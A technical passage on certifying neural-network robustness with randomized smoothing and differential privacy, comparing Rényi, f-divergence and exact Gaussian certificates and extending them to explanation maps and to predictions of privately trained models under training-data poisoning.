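Adding whole-number noise avoids this problem. Standard images store brightness as whole numbers from 0 to 255, so the mechanism can add the discrete Gaussian noise of Canonne and colleagues. This noise has the same Rényi bound as continuous Gaussian noise, so the same certificate holds. With σ = 127.5 brightness levels (0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1), the radius is about 132 levels. Single-precision arithmetic represents whole numbers up to about 16.8 million exactly, so the addition introduces no rounding error.

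Any rounding inside the network happens after the noise is added, so it counts as post-processing. Rounding can still affect the final calculation of r, so the certifier should round p1 and r down and round p2 up. The search for the best order can be approximate, because every order gives a valid radius.

### Certificates from any set of f-divergences

The argument by Li and colleagues uses little that is special to Rényi divergence. Dvijotham, Hayes and colleagues (2020), in *A Framework for Robustness Certification of Smoothed Classifiers Using F-Divergences*, extended it to the whole family of f-divergences, which have the form

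D_f(P‖Q) = E_{x∼Q}[f(P(x)/Q(x))]

for a convex function f with f(1) = 0. Different functions give familiar measures:

- f(t) = t^α − 1 gives e^{(α−1)D_α} − 1, so a Rényi bound at order α is an f-divergence bound in another form.
- f(t) = t log t gives the Kullback–Leibler divergence.
- f(t) = |t − 1|/2 gives the total variation distance.
- f(t) = max(t − e^ε, 0) gives the hockey-stick divergence, which is the additive δ needed at a given ε.

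Suppose we know an upper bound B_f on one or more of these divergences between the noisy attacked image and the noisy original. To certify "panda" against one rival label, we sort all noisy images into three groups: those the network labels "panda", those it labels with the rival, and the rest. Their probabilities on the original image are p1, p2 and p3 = 1 − p1 − p2. An attack changes them to unknown values q1, q2 and q3. The certification problem is to

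minimise q1 − q2, subject to
q1 + q2 + q3 = 1, with all three at least 0, and
p1·f(q1/p1) + p2·f(q2/p2) + p3·f(q3/p3) ≤ B_f for every f in the set.

If the minimum is positive, the rival cannot overtake. Merging outputs into groups never increases an f-divergence, so the problem has three unknowns regardless of image size. It is also convex, so standard software finds the global minimum. Each additional divergence adds one constraint, which may strengthen the certificate and cannot weaken it.

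Suppose "panda" has probability 0.9, the runner-up has 0.05, and several other labels share the remaining 0.05. With Gaussian noise of σ = 0.5 and a Rényi bound at order 1.4, the tie with the smallest Rényi divergence from these probabilities gives "panda" and the runner-up 0.425 each and the other labels 0.149 together. The certified radius is 0.62. If we treated every label except "panda" as a single rival with probability 0.1, the radius would be only 0.516.

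The researchers call this version of the problem information-limited because the only information it uses about the network is the label probabilities. Another way to solve it is through its Lagrangian dual, which *Reconcile Certified Robustness and Accuracy for DNN-based Smoothed Majority Vote Classifier* uses for noise on both the weights and the input.

*Reconcile Certified Robustness and Accuracy* (2025) assigns each outcome a value φ: +1 for the leading label, −1 for the rival and 0 for anything else. With a single constraint, the dual bound on q1 − q2 is

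κ − λB_f − λ · Σ_i p_i · f*((κ − φ_i)/λ),

where f*(u) is the largest value of ut − f(t) over t ≥ 0. Every choice of λ > 0 and κ gives a valid lower bound on q1 − q2, so an optimiser that stops early may lose some radius but cannot produce a false certificate.

For the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the best choice of λ and κ leads to a simple condition:

B_f < −log(1 − (√p1 − √p2)²).

This is the limit of Li and colleagues' formula as α decreases to 1, and it gives a radius of 0.505 in the two-label example. *CRFL* (2021) uses a closed form for the same divergence when noise is added to a model's parameters instead of its input.

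The exact approach of Cohen and colleagues needs the likelihood ratio of the two noise distributions at every output. *A Certified Robustness Framework for Backdoor Poisoning Attacks using f-Divergences* (2026) explains that this ratio is usually intractable when a procedure mixes random subsets of the data with several kinds of noise, and that every change to the noise or the attacker's powers requires a new derivation by hand. With f-divergences, the designer only has to supply new bounds B_f, and the optimisation stays the same.

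### Certifying an explanation

An explanation map scores each pixel of an image by its influence on a classifier's label. A doctor might use one to see which part of a skin photograph led to a diagnosis. An attacker may want to change the map but keep the label the same. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Certifiably Robust Interpretation via Rényi Differential Privacy*, show an attack that moves the highlighted region to the wrong part of the skin without changing the diagnosis.

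Users mostly care about the k highest-scoring pixels. Liu and colleagues call a map β-top-k robust if at least a fraction β of these pixels stays in the top k after any attack of the permitted size. With k = 10 and β = 0.8, an attacker can replace at most two of the ten.

Their method, Rényi-Robust-Smooth, works as follows:

1. Add random noise to the image T times and compute an explanation map for each noisy copy.
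2. Rank the pixels in each map, and replace the score of the pixel in place j with a fixed value v_j. These values decrease with rank and add up to 1.
3. Average the T maps.

The averaged scores also add up to 1, so we can read them as probabilities. Imagine computing one noisy map and then picking a pixel at random, with probability v_j of picking the one in place j. Over many repetitions, the chance of picking pixel i is its average score m_i. This procedure sees only the noisy image, so it is post-processing, and an attack cannot move the scores by a larger Rényi divergence than it moves the noise. Liu and colleagues reach the same result through a different inequality. (Their printed definition multiplies over the pixels where the proof needs a sum.)

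It remains to find the divergence that would displace too many pixels. Let k0 = ⌊(1 − β)k⌋ + 1, the smallest number of replacements that breaks the guarantee. The borderline pixels are the k0 lowest-scoring ones inside the top k and the k0 highest-scoring ones outside it. The theorem certifies the map if the noise keeps the divergence at or below

−log(2k0 · m + R),

where m is now the power mean of the borderline scores with exponent 1 − α, and R is the sum of all other scores. With k = 1 and β = 1 this is the label certificate of Li and colleagues.

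Suppose a map has five pixels with scores 0.35, 0.30, 0.15, 0.12 and 0.08, and the same two pixels must stay in the top two. The borderline scores are 0.30 and 0.15. With Gaussian noise of σ = 0.5, the certified ℓ2 radius is about 0.114, less than a quarter of the label's radius in the two-label example. In a real map with thousands of pixels, the scores on either side of the cut-off are usually almost equal, so only a β below 1 is realistic.

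The formula is sound when k0 = 1, but for larger k0 it can overstate the divergence an attack needs to succeed. The proof assumes that the attack with the smallest divergence makes all the borderline pixels tie, but a pixel that already has a low score can stay below the others. For example, with scores of 0.60, 0.11, 0.10, 0.10 and 0.09 and k = 2, the formula gives 0.313 as the minimum divergence needed to displace both leading pixels as α falls to 1. Changing the scores to 0.24, 0.15, 0.245, 0.245 and 0.12 displaces both at a divergence of 0.300. A numerical minimisation that allows unequal scores would correct this.

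The claim about ℓ∞ attacks has a more serious gap. For these attacks, Liu and colleagues use noise with density proportional to exp(−|z/s|^b), which is Gaussian for b = 2 and flatter in the middle for larger b. They calculate its divergence for a single number and apply the result to the whole image, but the noise is independent across pixel values, so the divergences add up. With b = 10 and a standard deviation of 0.1, shifting one value by 0.03 gives a Kullback–Leibler divergence of about 0.17. Shifting all 150,528 values of a 224-by-224 colour image gives about 25,000, which is far too large for a useful certificate. Gaussian noise with the same standard deviation would give about 6,800. The proof does cover ℓ1 attacks with Laplace noise and ℓ2 attacks with Gaussian noise, apart from the correction for larger k0.

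The experiments used VOC2007 photographs, the standard VGG-16 network and ℓ∞ attacks. In the table, "claimed" is the overlap the theorem was supposed to guarantee, and "measured" is the overlap that remained after an attack.

| Setting varied | Measured β | Claimed β |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Noise 0.07 | 0.535 | 0.169 |
| Noise 0.10 | 0.665 | 0.480 |
| Noise 0.20 | 0.745 | 0.707 |
| Noise 0.30 | 0.748 | 0.729 |
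| Attack size 0.02 | 0.674 | 0.672 |
| Attack size 0.03 | 0.656 | 0.508 |
| Attack size 0.04 | 0.628 | 0.271 |

The measured overlap never fell below the claimed one, but this is weak support for the theorem. In the main comparison, the attack targeted the plain gradient map of the undefended method, and the researchers then tested the smoothed maps on the same altered images. An attack optimised against the averaged ranks might reduce the overlap further.

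Under that attack, Rényi-Robust-Smooth kept about 10 percentage points more overlap than Sparsified SmoothGrad, an earlier smoothing method with a certificate for ℓ2 attacks. The difference was largest with few noisy copies. With 5 copies, Rényi-Robust-Smooth kept 51% and Sparsified SmoothGrad 22%; with 30, they kept 66% and 57%. Rényi-Robust-Smooth's highest-scoring pixels also fell inside the labelled object more often, so the extra stability did not make the maps less accurate.

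A few copies are enough to produce a stable map, but a certificate needs many more. Liu and colleagues bound the sampling error with Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far an average of independent values is likely to stray from its expectation. With 50 copies and 150,528 scores, the error margin must be 39% of the scores' possible range to give 95% confidence that every score is within it. Reducing the margin to 1% would take about 75,000 copies.

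Other outputs need a different measure of closeness. Kumar and Goldstein's *Center Smoothing* certifies networks that produce sets, images or text by measuring how far the whole output can move under a chosen distance, such as one based on the overlap between two image regions.

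## How much a Rényi certificate loses against the exact one

In the two-label example, with p1 = 0.9, p2 = 0.1 and Gaussian noise of σ = 0.5, the Rényi certificate of Li and colleagues gives a radius of 0.516. Cohen and colleagues proved that the largest certifiable radius from these numbers is 0.641. The Rényi certificate loses about a fifth of the radius, and this fraction is similar for almost any p1. The loss occurs because a Rényi bound uses one average of the likelihood ratio, whereas the exact certificate uses the ratio's whole distribution.

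### The worst possible classifier

Cohen and colleagues asked which classifier would be most vulnerable to a given attack. Let P be the distribution of noisy copies of the original image x, and let Q be the distribution after an attacker moves the image by a vector v of length r. The noisy images that the classifier labels "panda" form a region with probability p1 under P. Among classifiers with the same p1, the worst is the one whose "panda" region has the smallest probability under Q.

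The Neyman–Pearson lemma, a 1933 result about statistical tests, shows that this region consists of the images with the smallest likelihood ratio Q/P. Let S contain all images with a ratio of at most t, and let A be any other region with the same probability under P. The part of A outside S and the part of S outside A then also have equal probability under P. The ratio is above t on the first part and at most t on the second, so A has at least as much probability under Q as S does. *UniCR* (2022), which searches for the best noise distribution for a dataset, also states that, for a fixed probability under P, the region with the largest probability under Q consists of the images with the largest ratio.

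For Gaussian noise the ratio at a noisy image z is

Q(z)/P(z) = exp(v·(z − x)/σ² − r²/(2σ²)).

It depends only on how far z lies from x in the direction of the attack. The worst "panda" region is therefore everything on one side of a flat boundary at right angles to v. If we measure position along v in units of σ, it has a standard normal distribution under P, and the attack shifts its mean by r/σ. The boundary must lie at Φ⁻¹(p1), the point below which a standard normal variable falls with probability p1. After the attack, "panda" keeps a probability of at least

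Φ(Φ⁻¹(p1) − r/σ),

and by the mirror-image argument the runner-up reaches at most Φ(Φ⁻¹(p2) + r/σ). "Panda" stays ahead as long as the first number is larger, which gives the certified radius

r = (σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(p1) − Φ⁻¹(p2)).

In the two-label example Φ⁻¹(0.9) = 1.28 and Φ⁻¹(0.1) = −1.28, so r = 0.25 × 2.56 = 0.641.

No better formula is possible without more information about the network. The worst regions for "panda" and for the runner-up lie at opposite ends of the same line, so they don't overlap and a single classifier can have both. That classifier has exactly the observed p1 and p2, and any attack along v that is longer than r changes its label. For a linear two-class classifier, r is the true distance to the decision boundary. A deep network isn't linear and may withstand larger attacks, so "exact" here means the largest radius that can be proved from p1 and p2 alone.

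### Where each certificate loses

| Certificate | What it uses | Radius | Share of exact |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| PixelDP | One (ε, δ) pair from the classical formula | 0.195 | 30% |
| Probability preservation | A Rényi bound and one label's probability | 0.484 | 76% |
| Li and colleagues | A Rényi bound and both probabilities | 0.516 | 81% |
| Cohen and colleagues | The whole distribution of the ratio | 0.641 | 100% |

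PixelDP loses most of its radius because the classical formula for Gaussian noise overstates δ. With the smallest valid δ at each ε, PixelDP's condition would certify 0.524, slightly more than the Rényi method. The remaining loss comes from using one (ε, δ) pair for both labels. The upper bound on "dog" is tightest at ε = 0.82 and the lower bound on "panda" at ε = −0.82, and using these two values gives the exact radius, 0.641. So (ε, δ)-DP isn't inherently looser than Rényi differential privacy.

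Probability preservation does worse than the method of Li and colleagues because it ignores the probability that "panda" loses.

The last gap, from 0.516 to 0.641, comes from post-processing. At a radius of 0.641, the Rényi divergence of order 1.5 between the two distributions of noisy images is 1.23. The worst classifier changes the label probabilities from 0.9 and 0.1 to 0.5 and 0.5, which is a divergence of 0.80. The remaining divergence is lost when the classifier merges all noisy images into two labels. The Rényi certificate has to allow for a classifier that preserves the full divergence, but none exists for Gaussian noise. The likelihood ratio would have to be constant within each label's region, and the Gaussian ratio takes every value from zero to infinity.

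The next table repeats the comparison for other values of p1, again with two labels and σ = 0.5.

| p1 | Exact radius | Best Rényi radius | Share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.6 | 0.127 | 0.101 | 80% |
| 0.9 | 0.641 | 0.516 | 81% |
| 0.99 | 1.163 | 0.954 | 82% |
| 0.999 | 1.545 | 1.288 | 83% |

To get a radius of 0.641 from a Rényi certificate, a designer would have to raise σ from 0.5 to 0.62, and p1 would have to stay at 0.9 under the heavier noise.

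### Hockey-stick divergences and the privacy profile

The hockey-stick divergence H_β(Q‖P) is the most by which Q's probability of any event can exceed β times P's. It takes its name from the graph of max(t − β, 0), which is flat and then rises. With β = e^ε, it is the smallest δ that works for this pair of distributions at that ε. A mechanism's privacy profile δ(ε) is the largest such value over all adjacent inputs. For Gaussian noise and an attack of size r, with μ = r/σ, it is

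δ(ε) = Φ(μ/2 − ε/μ) − e^ε · Φ(−μ/2 − ε/μ).

At r = 0.641 and ε = 0.82, δ is 0.273. The probability of "dog" can then rise to at most 2.27 × 0.1 + 0.273 = 0.5, which is a tie.

Hockey-stick divergences are the building blocks of all the other f-divergences. *A Certified Robustness Framework for Backdoor Poisoning Attacks using f-Divergences* gives the general formula, which for the Rényi divergence becomes

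e^{(α−1)D_α(Q‖P)} − 1 = α(α − 1) · ∫₀^∞ β^{α−2} H_β(Q‖P) dβ,

where we subtract 1 − β from H_β when β is below 1. A Rényi bound at order α therefore limits one weighted total over all thresholds β. At order 2 every threshold has the same weight, and higher orders put more weight on large thresholds. The two-label certificate needs the value at a single threshold, β = 2.27, and a bound on the total allows that value to be larger than it really is. With more than two labels, two thresholds are enough. Dvijotham and colleagues proved that their convex problem gives the exact certificate once it includes the right two hockey-stick bounds.

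### Trade-off curves

*f*-differential privacy, or f-DP, describes the same information as a guessing game. (Its f has nothing to do with f-divergences.) An observer sees one output and must decide whether it came from the original input or the altered one. If he claims "altered" too readily, he raises false alarms, and if he is too cautious, he misses real alterations. The trade-off curve gives the lowest possible miss rate for each false-alarm rate a. A mechanism satisfies f-DP if, for every pair of adjacent inputs, this curve never falls below the fixed curve f. The definition comes from Dong, Roth and Su (2019), in *Gaussian Differential Privacy*. For Gaussian noise the curve is

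G_μ(a) = Φ(Φ⁻¹(1 − a) − μ).

We can treat a classifier as a test of whether someone altered the image, where the output "dog" means yes. On the original image, "dog" has probability 0.1, which is the false-alarm rate. At r = 0.641 the miss rate is at least G_1.28(0.1) = 0.5, so "dog" has probability at most 0.5 on the attacked image. Lyu, Shaikh and colleagues (2024) turned this argument into a general certificate in *Adaptive Randomized Smoothing*. The label cannot change if f(1 − p1) > 1 − f(p2), and for Gaussian noise this condition gives the radius of Cohen and colleagues.

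The trade-off curve and the privacy profile determine each other. Each pair (ε, δ) implies that the miss rate is at least e^{−ε}(1 − δ − a), which is a straight line in a. The trade-off curve is the upper edge of all these lines:

f(a) = the maximum over ε of e^{−ε}(1 − δ(ε) − a).

Here ε must also range over negative values. *Provable Robustness against Backdoor Attacks via the Primal-Dual Perspective on Differential Privacy* (2026) also proves the conversion for one-directional changes, such as when an attacker can add records but not remove them. Treating additions and removals separately can give a stronger guarantee than using a single bound for both.

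### Does the whole Rényi curve recover the exact radius?

The full Rényi curve determines the exact certificate if the curve itself is exact, but not if it is only an upper bound. The Rényi curve of one pair of distributions gives the moments of the likelihood ratio at every order. When these moments are finite over a range of orders, they determine the ratio's distribution, and therefore the privacy profile and the exact certificate. *Laplace Transform Interpretation of Differential Privacy* (2024) shows that the Rényi curve and the profile are two representations of the same function.

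However, a certificate usually uses the curve only as an upper limit on the divergence at each order, and many different mechanisms satisfy the same limits. Suppose a mechanism returns "dog" with probability 0.1 on the original image and 0.5 on the attacked one, and "panda" otherwise. At every order, its divergence is no larger than that of Gaussian noise with σ = 0.5 and an attack of size 0.516. A certificate based only on the Gaussian limits must also hold for this mechanism, so it cannot cover attacks larger than 0.516, however many orders are checked. The Gaussian privacy profile would rule this mechanism out, because at ε = 0.82 the mechanism needs a δ of 0.273 and the Gaussian noise needs only 0.174.

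*Laplace Transform Interpretation of Differential Privacy* describes the same problem using randomised response and Gaussian noise. One pair of distributions can have a lower Rényi curve than another at every order without having a lower privacy profile. Checking that the limits are attainable does not solve this problem. Riess and colleagues note that a curve is the exact Rényi curve of some mechanism if and only if (α − 1)ε(α) is convex in α. The Gaussian line meets this condition, but it is still an upper bound on the two-label mechanism's curve.

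For plain Gaussian noise, the designer knows the noise distribution and can avoid the loss by using the exact formula. The loss matters for procedures with many steps, where researchers may have derived only an upper bound on the curve.

### Uniform noise

The Rényi method gives a certified radius of zero when the noise is uniform. Suppose the mechanism adds to each pixel value a number drawn uniformly from −γ to γ. If an attacker raises one pixel from 0.4 to 0.5, its noisy value can exceed 0.4 + γ, which was impossible before the attack. The likelihood ratio is infinite for those values, so the Rényi divergence is infinite at every order α above 1, and the mechanism does not satisfy (α, ε)-RDP for any finite ε.

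Hockey-stick divergences remain finite. Let θ be the share of noisy images that are possible after the attack but were impossible before it:

θ = 1 − Π_i (1 − |v_i|/(2γ)),

provided no pixel moves by more than 2γ. Wherever both images could have produced the output, the two densities are equal. The hockey-stick divergence is therefore θ for every β of at least 1, and the attack can change the probability of any event by at most θ. "Panda" keeps its lead while θ is below (p1 − p2)/2.

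In the two-label example the limit is θ = 0.4. Uniform noise with a standard deviation of 0.5 has γ = 0.866. An attack of ℓ1 size r is strongest when it changes a single pixel value, which gives θ = r/(2γ). Setting θ to 0.4 gives an exact ℓ1 radius of 0.8 × 0.866 = 0.693, which is larger than the radius for Laplace noise (0.569) or Gaussian noise (0.641) of the same standard deviation. This is consistent with experiments by Yang and colleagues, cited in *A Certified Robustness Framework*, in which uniform noise worked best against ℓ1 attacks and Gaussian noise worked best against ℓ2 and ℓ∞ attacks.

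The same paper lists a Rényi formula for uniform noise, log(1 − θ)/(α − 1). It can hold only for α below 1, since the divergence would be negative for α above 1. Mironov's definition excludes orders below 1, and they would help only a little, since the best of them certifies θ only up to about 0.106, or an ℓ1 radius of 0.18.

### What Rényi bounds do better

Exact curves are harder to combine. When a mechanism adds independent noise to several quantities, the Rényi divergences add up, so a designer can calculate each one separately. The hockey-stick divergence of a combination isn't a function of the separate values at the same β. It is an average, over the first output, of the second divergence at a threshold that depends on that output:

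H_β(Q1 × Q2 ‖ P1 × P2) = E_{x∼Q1}[H_{β/Λ(x)}(Q2‖P2)], where Λ(x) = Q1(x)/P1(x).

This formula uses the plain form of H_β, with nothing subtracted when β is below 1. Repeating it for every pixel or training step amounts to a convolution, which gives the distribution of a sum of independent variables, here the log-likelihood ratios. Even Laplace noise on many pixels has no simple closed form, so *A Certified Robustness Framework* uses numerical integration. *Optimal Accounting of Differential Privacy via Characteristic Function* (2021) works with the characteristic function, the average of e^{itL}, where L is the log-likelihood ratio. These functions multiply under composition and lose no information, but the user has to invert the product numerically to obtain δ.

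Gaussian noise is a convenient exception because steps with parameters μ1 and μ2 combine into one with parameter √(μ1² + μ2²). Dong, Roth and Su proved a central limit theorem: when many steps each reveal very little, their combined trade-off curve approaches a Gaussian one. For example, Laplace noise with a standard deviation of 0.5 has scale 0.354, so against an attack spread thinly over thousands of pixels, it protects about as well as Gaussian noise with σ = 0.354.

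If the exact Rényi curve of every step is available and doesn't depend on earlier outputs, adding the curves loses nothing. The only loss occurs at the end, when the certifier turns the total into a statement about labels. A long chain behaves almost like Gaussian noise, by the central limit theorem, so this loss is about a fifth of the radius whether the chain has fifty steps or five thousand. Loose bounds on the individual steps add further loss, which accumulates over the chain.

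### Adaptive Randomized Smoothing

Cohen and colleagues' exact analysis made no use of differential privacy. Lyu and colleagues brought it back because of composition, which lets them certify a classifier that examines an image in several noisy steps and chooses each step in the light of earlier ones. If step i adds Gaussian noise of scale σ_i, the exact radius is the one for a single step with scale σ, where

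1/σ² = 1/σ_1² + 1/σ_2² + … + 1/σ_k².

A non-adaptive classifier that optimally averaged k noisy copies would have the same σ, so adapting to earlier outputs does not weaken the guarantee. Earlier methods that adjusted σ to each test image often lacked a valid proof, because an attacker who changes the image can also change the chosen σ.

Lyu and colleagues used two steps to defend against ℓ∞ attacks, which can change every pixel value by up to r:

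1. Add noise of scale σ_1 to the image. A small network looks at the noisy copy and produces a mask, which gives each pixel value a weight between 0 and 1 according to its relevance.
2. Multiply the original image by the mask and add fresh noise. The scale of this noise is σ_2 times the root-mean-square weight in the mask.
3. Average the two noisy images, weighted to minimise the remaining noise, and pass the result to the classifier.

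The second step needs less noise because the mask shrinks the attack. Suppose the mask keeps a tenth of the pixel values and sets the rest to zero. An attacker who changes all d values by r moves the full image by an ℓ2 distance of r√d, but the masked image by only r√(d/10). The second step can therefore use 0.32σ_2 for the same guarantee. Lyu and colleagues set both σ_1 and σ_2 to √2 · σ, so the noise on the relevant pixels falls to 0.45σ. The mask does not reduce the noise needed against ℓ2 attacks, because the attacker can concentrate the whole change on the pixels that the mask keeps.

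To test the design, they pasted CIFAR-10 photographs onto larger, irrelevant backgrounds. The table gives accuracy without an attack at σ = 1.0. The middle column shows the best of four other smoothing methods, including the standard one.

| Image side (pixels) | Standard smoothing | Best other method | Adaptive smoothing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 32 (no background) | 48.0% | 48.0% | 49.3% |
| 48 | 42.5% | 45.1% | 47.6% |
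| 64 | 41.3% | 42.2% | 50.4% |
| 96 | 33.8% | 41.3% | 56.3% |

These figures come from 200 test images, so differences of one or two points mean little, but the 15-point lead at 96 pixels is clear. On the task of telling whether the mouth in a face photograph was slightly open, certified accuracy at an ℓ∞ radius of 0.004 (about one brightness level out of 255) rose from 45.0% to 79.3% with σ = 0.5.

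The gain on ordinary ImageNet photographs was small. With σ = 0.5, certified accuracy at a radius of 0.001 rose from 48.9% to 50.5%. The large gains came on tasks the researchers had designed to contain many irrelevant pixels. Certifying one small image also took 26 seconds instead of 12.

Mironov's composition theorem would certify the same two-step classifier, since the Rényi curves of the two steps add up to the curve for σ, but the radius would be about a fifth smaller. The advantage of f-DP is therefore its tightness, and it is easy to use here because both steps add Gaussian noise. *Provable Robustness against Backdoor Attacks* points out that f-DP offers no practical way to combine arbitrary mechanisms, and instead composes privacy profiles numerically to cover training and prediction together.

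### Limits that better mathematics does not remove

Even an exact certificate needs a network that can recognise noisy images. In Cohen and colleagues' 2019 ImageNet tests, certified accuracy fell from 49% at an ℓ2 radius of 0.5 to 37% at 1.0, 19% at 2.0 and 12% at 3.0, even with the best noise level they tested for each radius.

Researchers have since tried to improve the base network, for example by adding adversarial training or by using a diffusion model to remove the noise before classification. *Reconcile Certified Robustness and Accuracy for DNN-based Smoothed Majority Vote Classifier* instead adds a training penalty that limits how far each layer can stretch its input. These methods raise p1 but leave the formula for the radius unchanged.

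The number of noisy runs limits the exact radius, as it does the Rényi radius. Cohen and colleagues used 100,000 runs per image and an error probability of 0.1%, which limits the exact radius to about 3.8σ. Certifying one ImageNet photograph took 110 seconds.

The number of pixels is the main obstacle to certifying robustness against ℓ∞ attacks. In an image with d pixel values, an ℓ∞ attack of size r can cover an ℓ2 distance of r√d, so the ℓ∞ radius is the ℓ2 radius divided by √d. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has √d ≈ 388. In the two-label example the ℓ∞ radius is 0.641/388 ≈ 0.0017, less than half a brightness level. To certify a change of 8 levels with the same p1, σ would have to be about 9.5 times the full range from black to white, which would make any photograph unrecognisable. Lyu and colleagues cite proofs by Blum and colleagues, Kumar and colleagues, and Wu and colleagues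 that the factor √d is unavoidable for a large family of noise distributions, so changing the noise does not solve the problem.

Cohen and colleagues observe that higher-resolution images can tolerate more noise. If a photograph grows from 56 to 224 pixels on each side, 16 pixels cover the area that one covered before, and averaging them cuts the noise by a factor of 4. This allows four times the σ and gives four times the ℓ2 radius. But √d also grows by a factor of 4, so the ℓ∞ radius does not change.

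## Certifying predictions against poisoned training data

For Gaussian noise on a test image, the exact formula of Cohen and colleagues gives a larger certified radius than a Rényi bound. Private training is harder to analyse exactly because it takes thousands of noisy steps, each on a random part of the data. Rényi curves can be added across those steps, which gives a simple way to prove that poisoning does not change a prediction.

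The mechanism is now the whole training algorithm, which takes the training set as input and outputs the trained weights. Two training sets are adjacent if an attacker can turn one into the other by adding or removing at most r records. The smoothed classifier trains many networks on the same data with fresh randomness and returns the label that most of them predict. Here p1 is the probability that a newly trained network predicts the leading label.

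### How DP-SGD trains a network

The private training method of Abadi and colleagues is known as DP-SGD, short for differentially private stochastic gradient descent. It works as follows:

1. Put each training record into the batch with probability q, independently of the others.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss for each record in the batch separately. If its ℓ2 length exceeds a fixed clipping norm C, shorten it to length C.
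3. Add up the clipped gradients, and add Gaussian noise with standard deviation σC to every coordinate of the sum.
4. Divide by the expected batch size and move the weights a small step against the result.
5. Repeat for T steps.

Clipping limits what an attacker can achieve with one record. A mislabelled photograph might have a gradient 50 times as long as a typical one, but after clipping it changes the sum of the gradients by at most the clipping threshold, C. The noise added to the sum then hides most of that change.

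The limit holds only if each record affects no gradient but its own. Batch normalisation, a common layer that rescales values using averages over the batch, violates this condition because one record changes the gradients of all the others. The experiments in *Provable Robustness against Backdoor Attacks via the Primal-Dual Perspective on Differential Privacy* avoid the problem by freezing those averages at values from earlier training on other data. The update rule in step 4 is less restricted, because any rule that uses only the noisy sums and earlier weights is post-processing. This includes popular optimisers such as Adam.

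### The Rényi curve of a sampled step

Suppose one training set contains an extra record. Fix the rest of the batch, which has the same distribution in both cases, and measure everything in units of C. Without the extra record, the noisy sum is Gaussian. With it, the sum has the same Gaussian distribution with probability 1 − q, and with probability q its centre moves by at most 1. Only the direction of the movement matters, so the problem reduces to comparing two distributions on a line:

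P = (1 − q)·N(0, σ²) + q·N(1, σ²) and Q = N(0, σ²).

The likelihood ratio at x is 1 − q + q·e^{(2x−1)/(2σ²)}. For a whole-number order α, we can expand its α-th power with the binomial theorem and average each term over Q, which gives

ε(α) = (1/(α − 1)) · log Σ_j C(α, j) · (1 − q)^{α−j} · q^j · e^{j(j−1)/(2σ²)},

where j runs from 0 to α and C(α, j) is the number of ways to choose j items from α. Mironov, Talwar and Zhang proved in 2019 that the divergence in the other direction is never larger, so this is the curve for one step.

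At order 2 the formula is log(1 + q²(e^{1/σ²} − 1)). With σ = 3 and batches of about 128 records from the 60,000 digits of MNIST, q ≈ 0.0021 and one step has a divergence of about 0.0000005, compared with 0.11 if every batch contained the whole dataset. Sampling reduces the divergence by a factor of roughly 1/q² because the attacker doesn't know which steps will use his record. The benefit disappears at high orders, because above order 112 or so the last term of the sum dominates and the divergence climbs steeply.

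At the low orders that matter for certificates, the sampled step behaves almost like a Gaussian step with noise σ/q, here about 1,400. Adding the curves over T steps gives roughly the curve of a single Gaussian step with noise σ/(q√T). By post-processing, the total bound on the noisy sums also holds for the weights and for the predicted label of any test image. The bound doesn't depend on the network's size or on how the attacker chose the records.

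### How much damage k records can do

The first guarantees of this kind concerned average damage rather than individual predictions. *Data Poisoning against Differentially-Private Learners* (Ma, Zhu and Hsu, 2019) defines a cost function for the attacker that is low when the trained model does what he wants. The cost can be the distance between the trained weights and his target weights, or the model's error measured against the labels he wants it to give. He knows the data, the training method and the noise distribution, but not the noise that will be drawn.

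Let J be the average cost on clean data. If the cost is never negative and training satisfies ε-DP, then after the attacker changes k records the average cost is still at least

e^{−kε} · J.

The proof applies the tail-area argument behind PixelDP once for each changed record. The attacker must therefore change at least log(τ)/ε records to divide the cost by τ. With ε = 0.1, the attacker must change at least 7 records to halve the cost and at least 24 to cut it to a tenth.

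Under (ε, δ)-DP the cost must also have a maximum, and the guarantee runs out after finitely many changes. With ε = 0.1, δ = 0.00001 and a clean cost of half the maximum, the theorem no longer rules out a cost of zero once the attacker changes 86 records. A Rényi bound avoids this. If the divergence of order α after k changes is at most ε and the largest possible cost is M, probability preservation gives an average cost of at least

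e^{−ε} · J · (J/M)^{1/(α−1)},

which stays above zero for every k for which ε is finite.

Ma and colleagues also built attacks to see how close an adversary can come to these limits. Their attacker first selected k records and then adjusted them by gradient descent, averaging over the learner's noise. The best selection method first allowed changes to every record, with a penalty for large changes, and then kept the k records that had changed most. They attacked linear and logistic regression models made private by adding noise to the training objective or the final weights.

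On a set of 317 points in the plane with ε = 0.1, the attacker tried to push the weights towards a target. The average cost was 3.43 when the attacker changed 10 points and 1.20 when all 317 were changed. For 317 changes, the theorem would permit the cost to fall by a factor of more than 10^13. Ma and colleagues suggest that the gap arises because their attack may be too weak and because the bound does not reflect how the particular learner works. The second reason must account for much of the gap, since bounded points can have only a limited effect on a regression model.

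The attacks still succeeded when k was large. In medical data on 310 patients, the attacker tried to make a model label ten patients with abnormal spines as normal, and reached the cost level that indicates success against both kinds of noise. In a set of 1,598 wines, changing 100 records substantially raised the predicted quality of a very poor wine, although the privacy guarantee in that experiment was weaker (ε = 1).

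These bounds have the practical advantage of needing only one trained model. But even when the average damage is low, an attacker could still flip the one prediction they care about.

### A certificate for a single prediction

Liu, Cullen and colleagues (2023), in *Enhancing the Antidote*, certified individual predictions of privately trained networks. They are a different group from the one that certified explanation maps. Let ε(α) be the Rényi curve for r changed records. Probability preservation limits how far the leading label can fall and how far the runner-up can rise, so the prediction is safe if

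e^{−ε(α)} · p1^{α/(α−1)} > (e^{ε(β)} · p2)^{(β−1)/β}

for some pair of orders α and β. The two sides are separate bounds, so each can use its own best order. A binary search finds the largest r that passes.

A network usually scores each label as well as giving a final answer, so Liu and colleagues tried both a vote, in which each network counts once for its top label, and an average of the scores. The vote certified moderately confident predictions against more changes to the training data than the average did, but the average did better for very confident predictions.

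The remaining problem is the curve for r records. Mironov's generic rule for groups loses too much, as the Gaussian example with 193 and 32 altered records showed, and it ignores sampling. If q is small, most batches contain none of the altered records, however the attacker chose them. Liu and colleagues used this fact directly. The chance that a batch contains at least one of r altered records is

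q′ = 1 − (1 − q)^r,

and their theorem inserts q′ in place of q in the one-record formula. With 80 altered records and the MNIST batches above, q′ is about 0.16.

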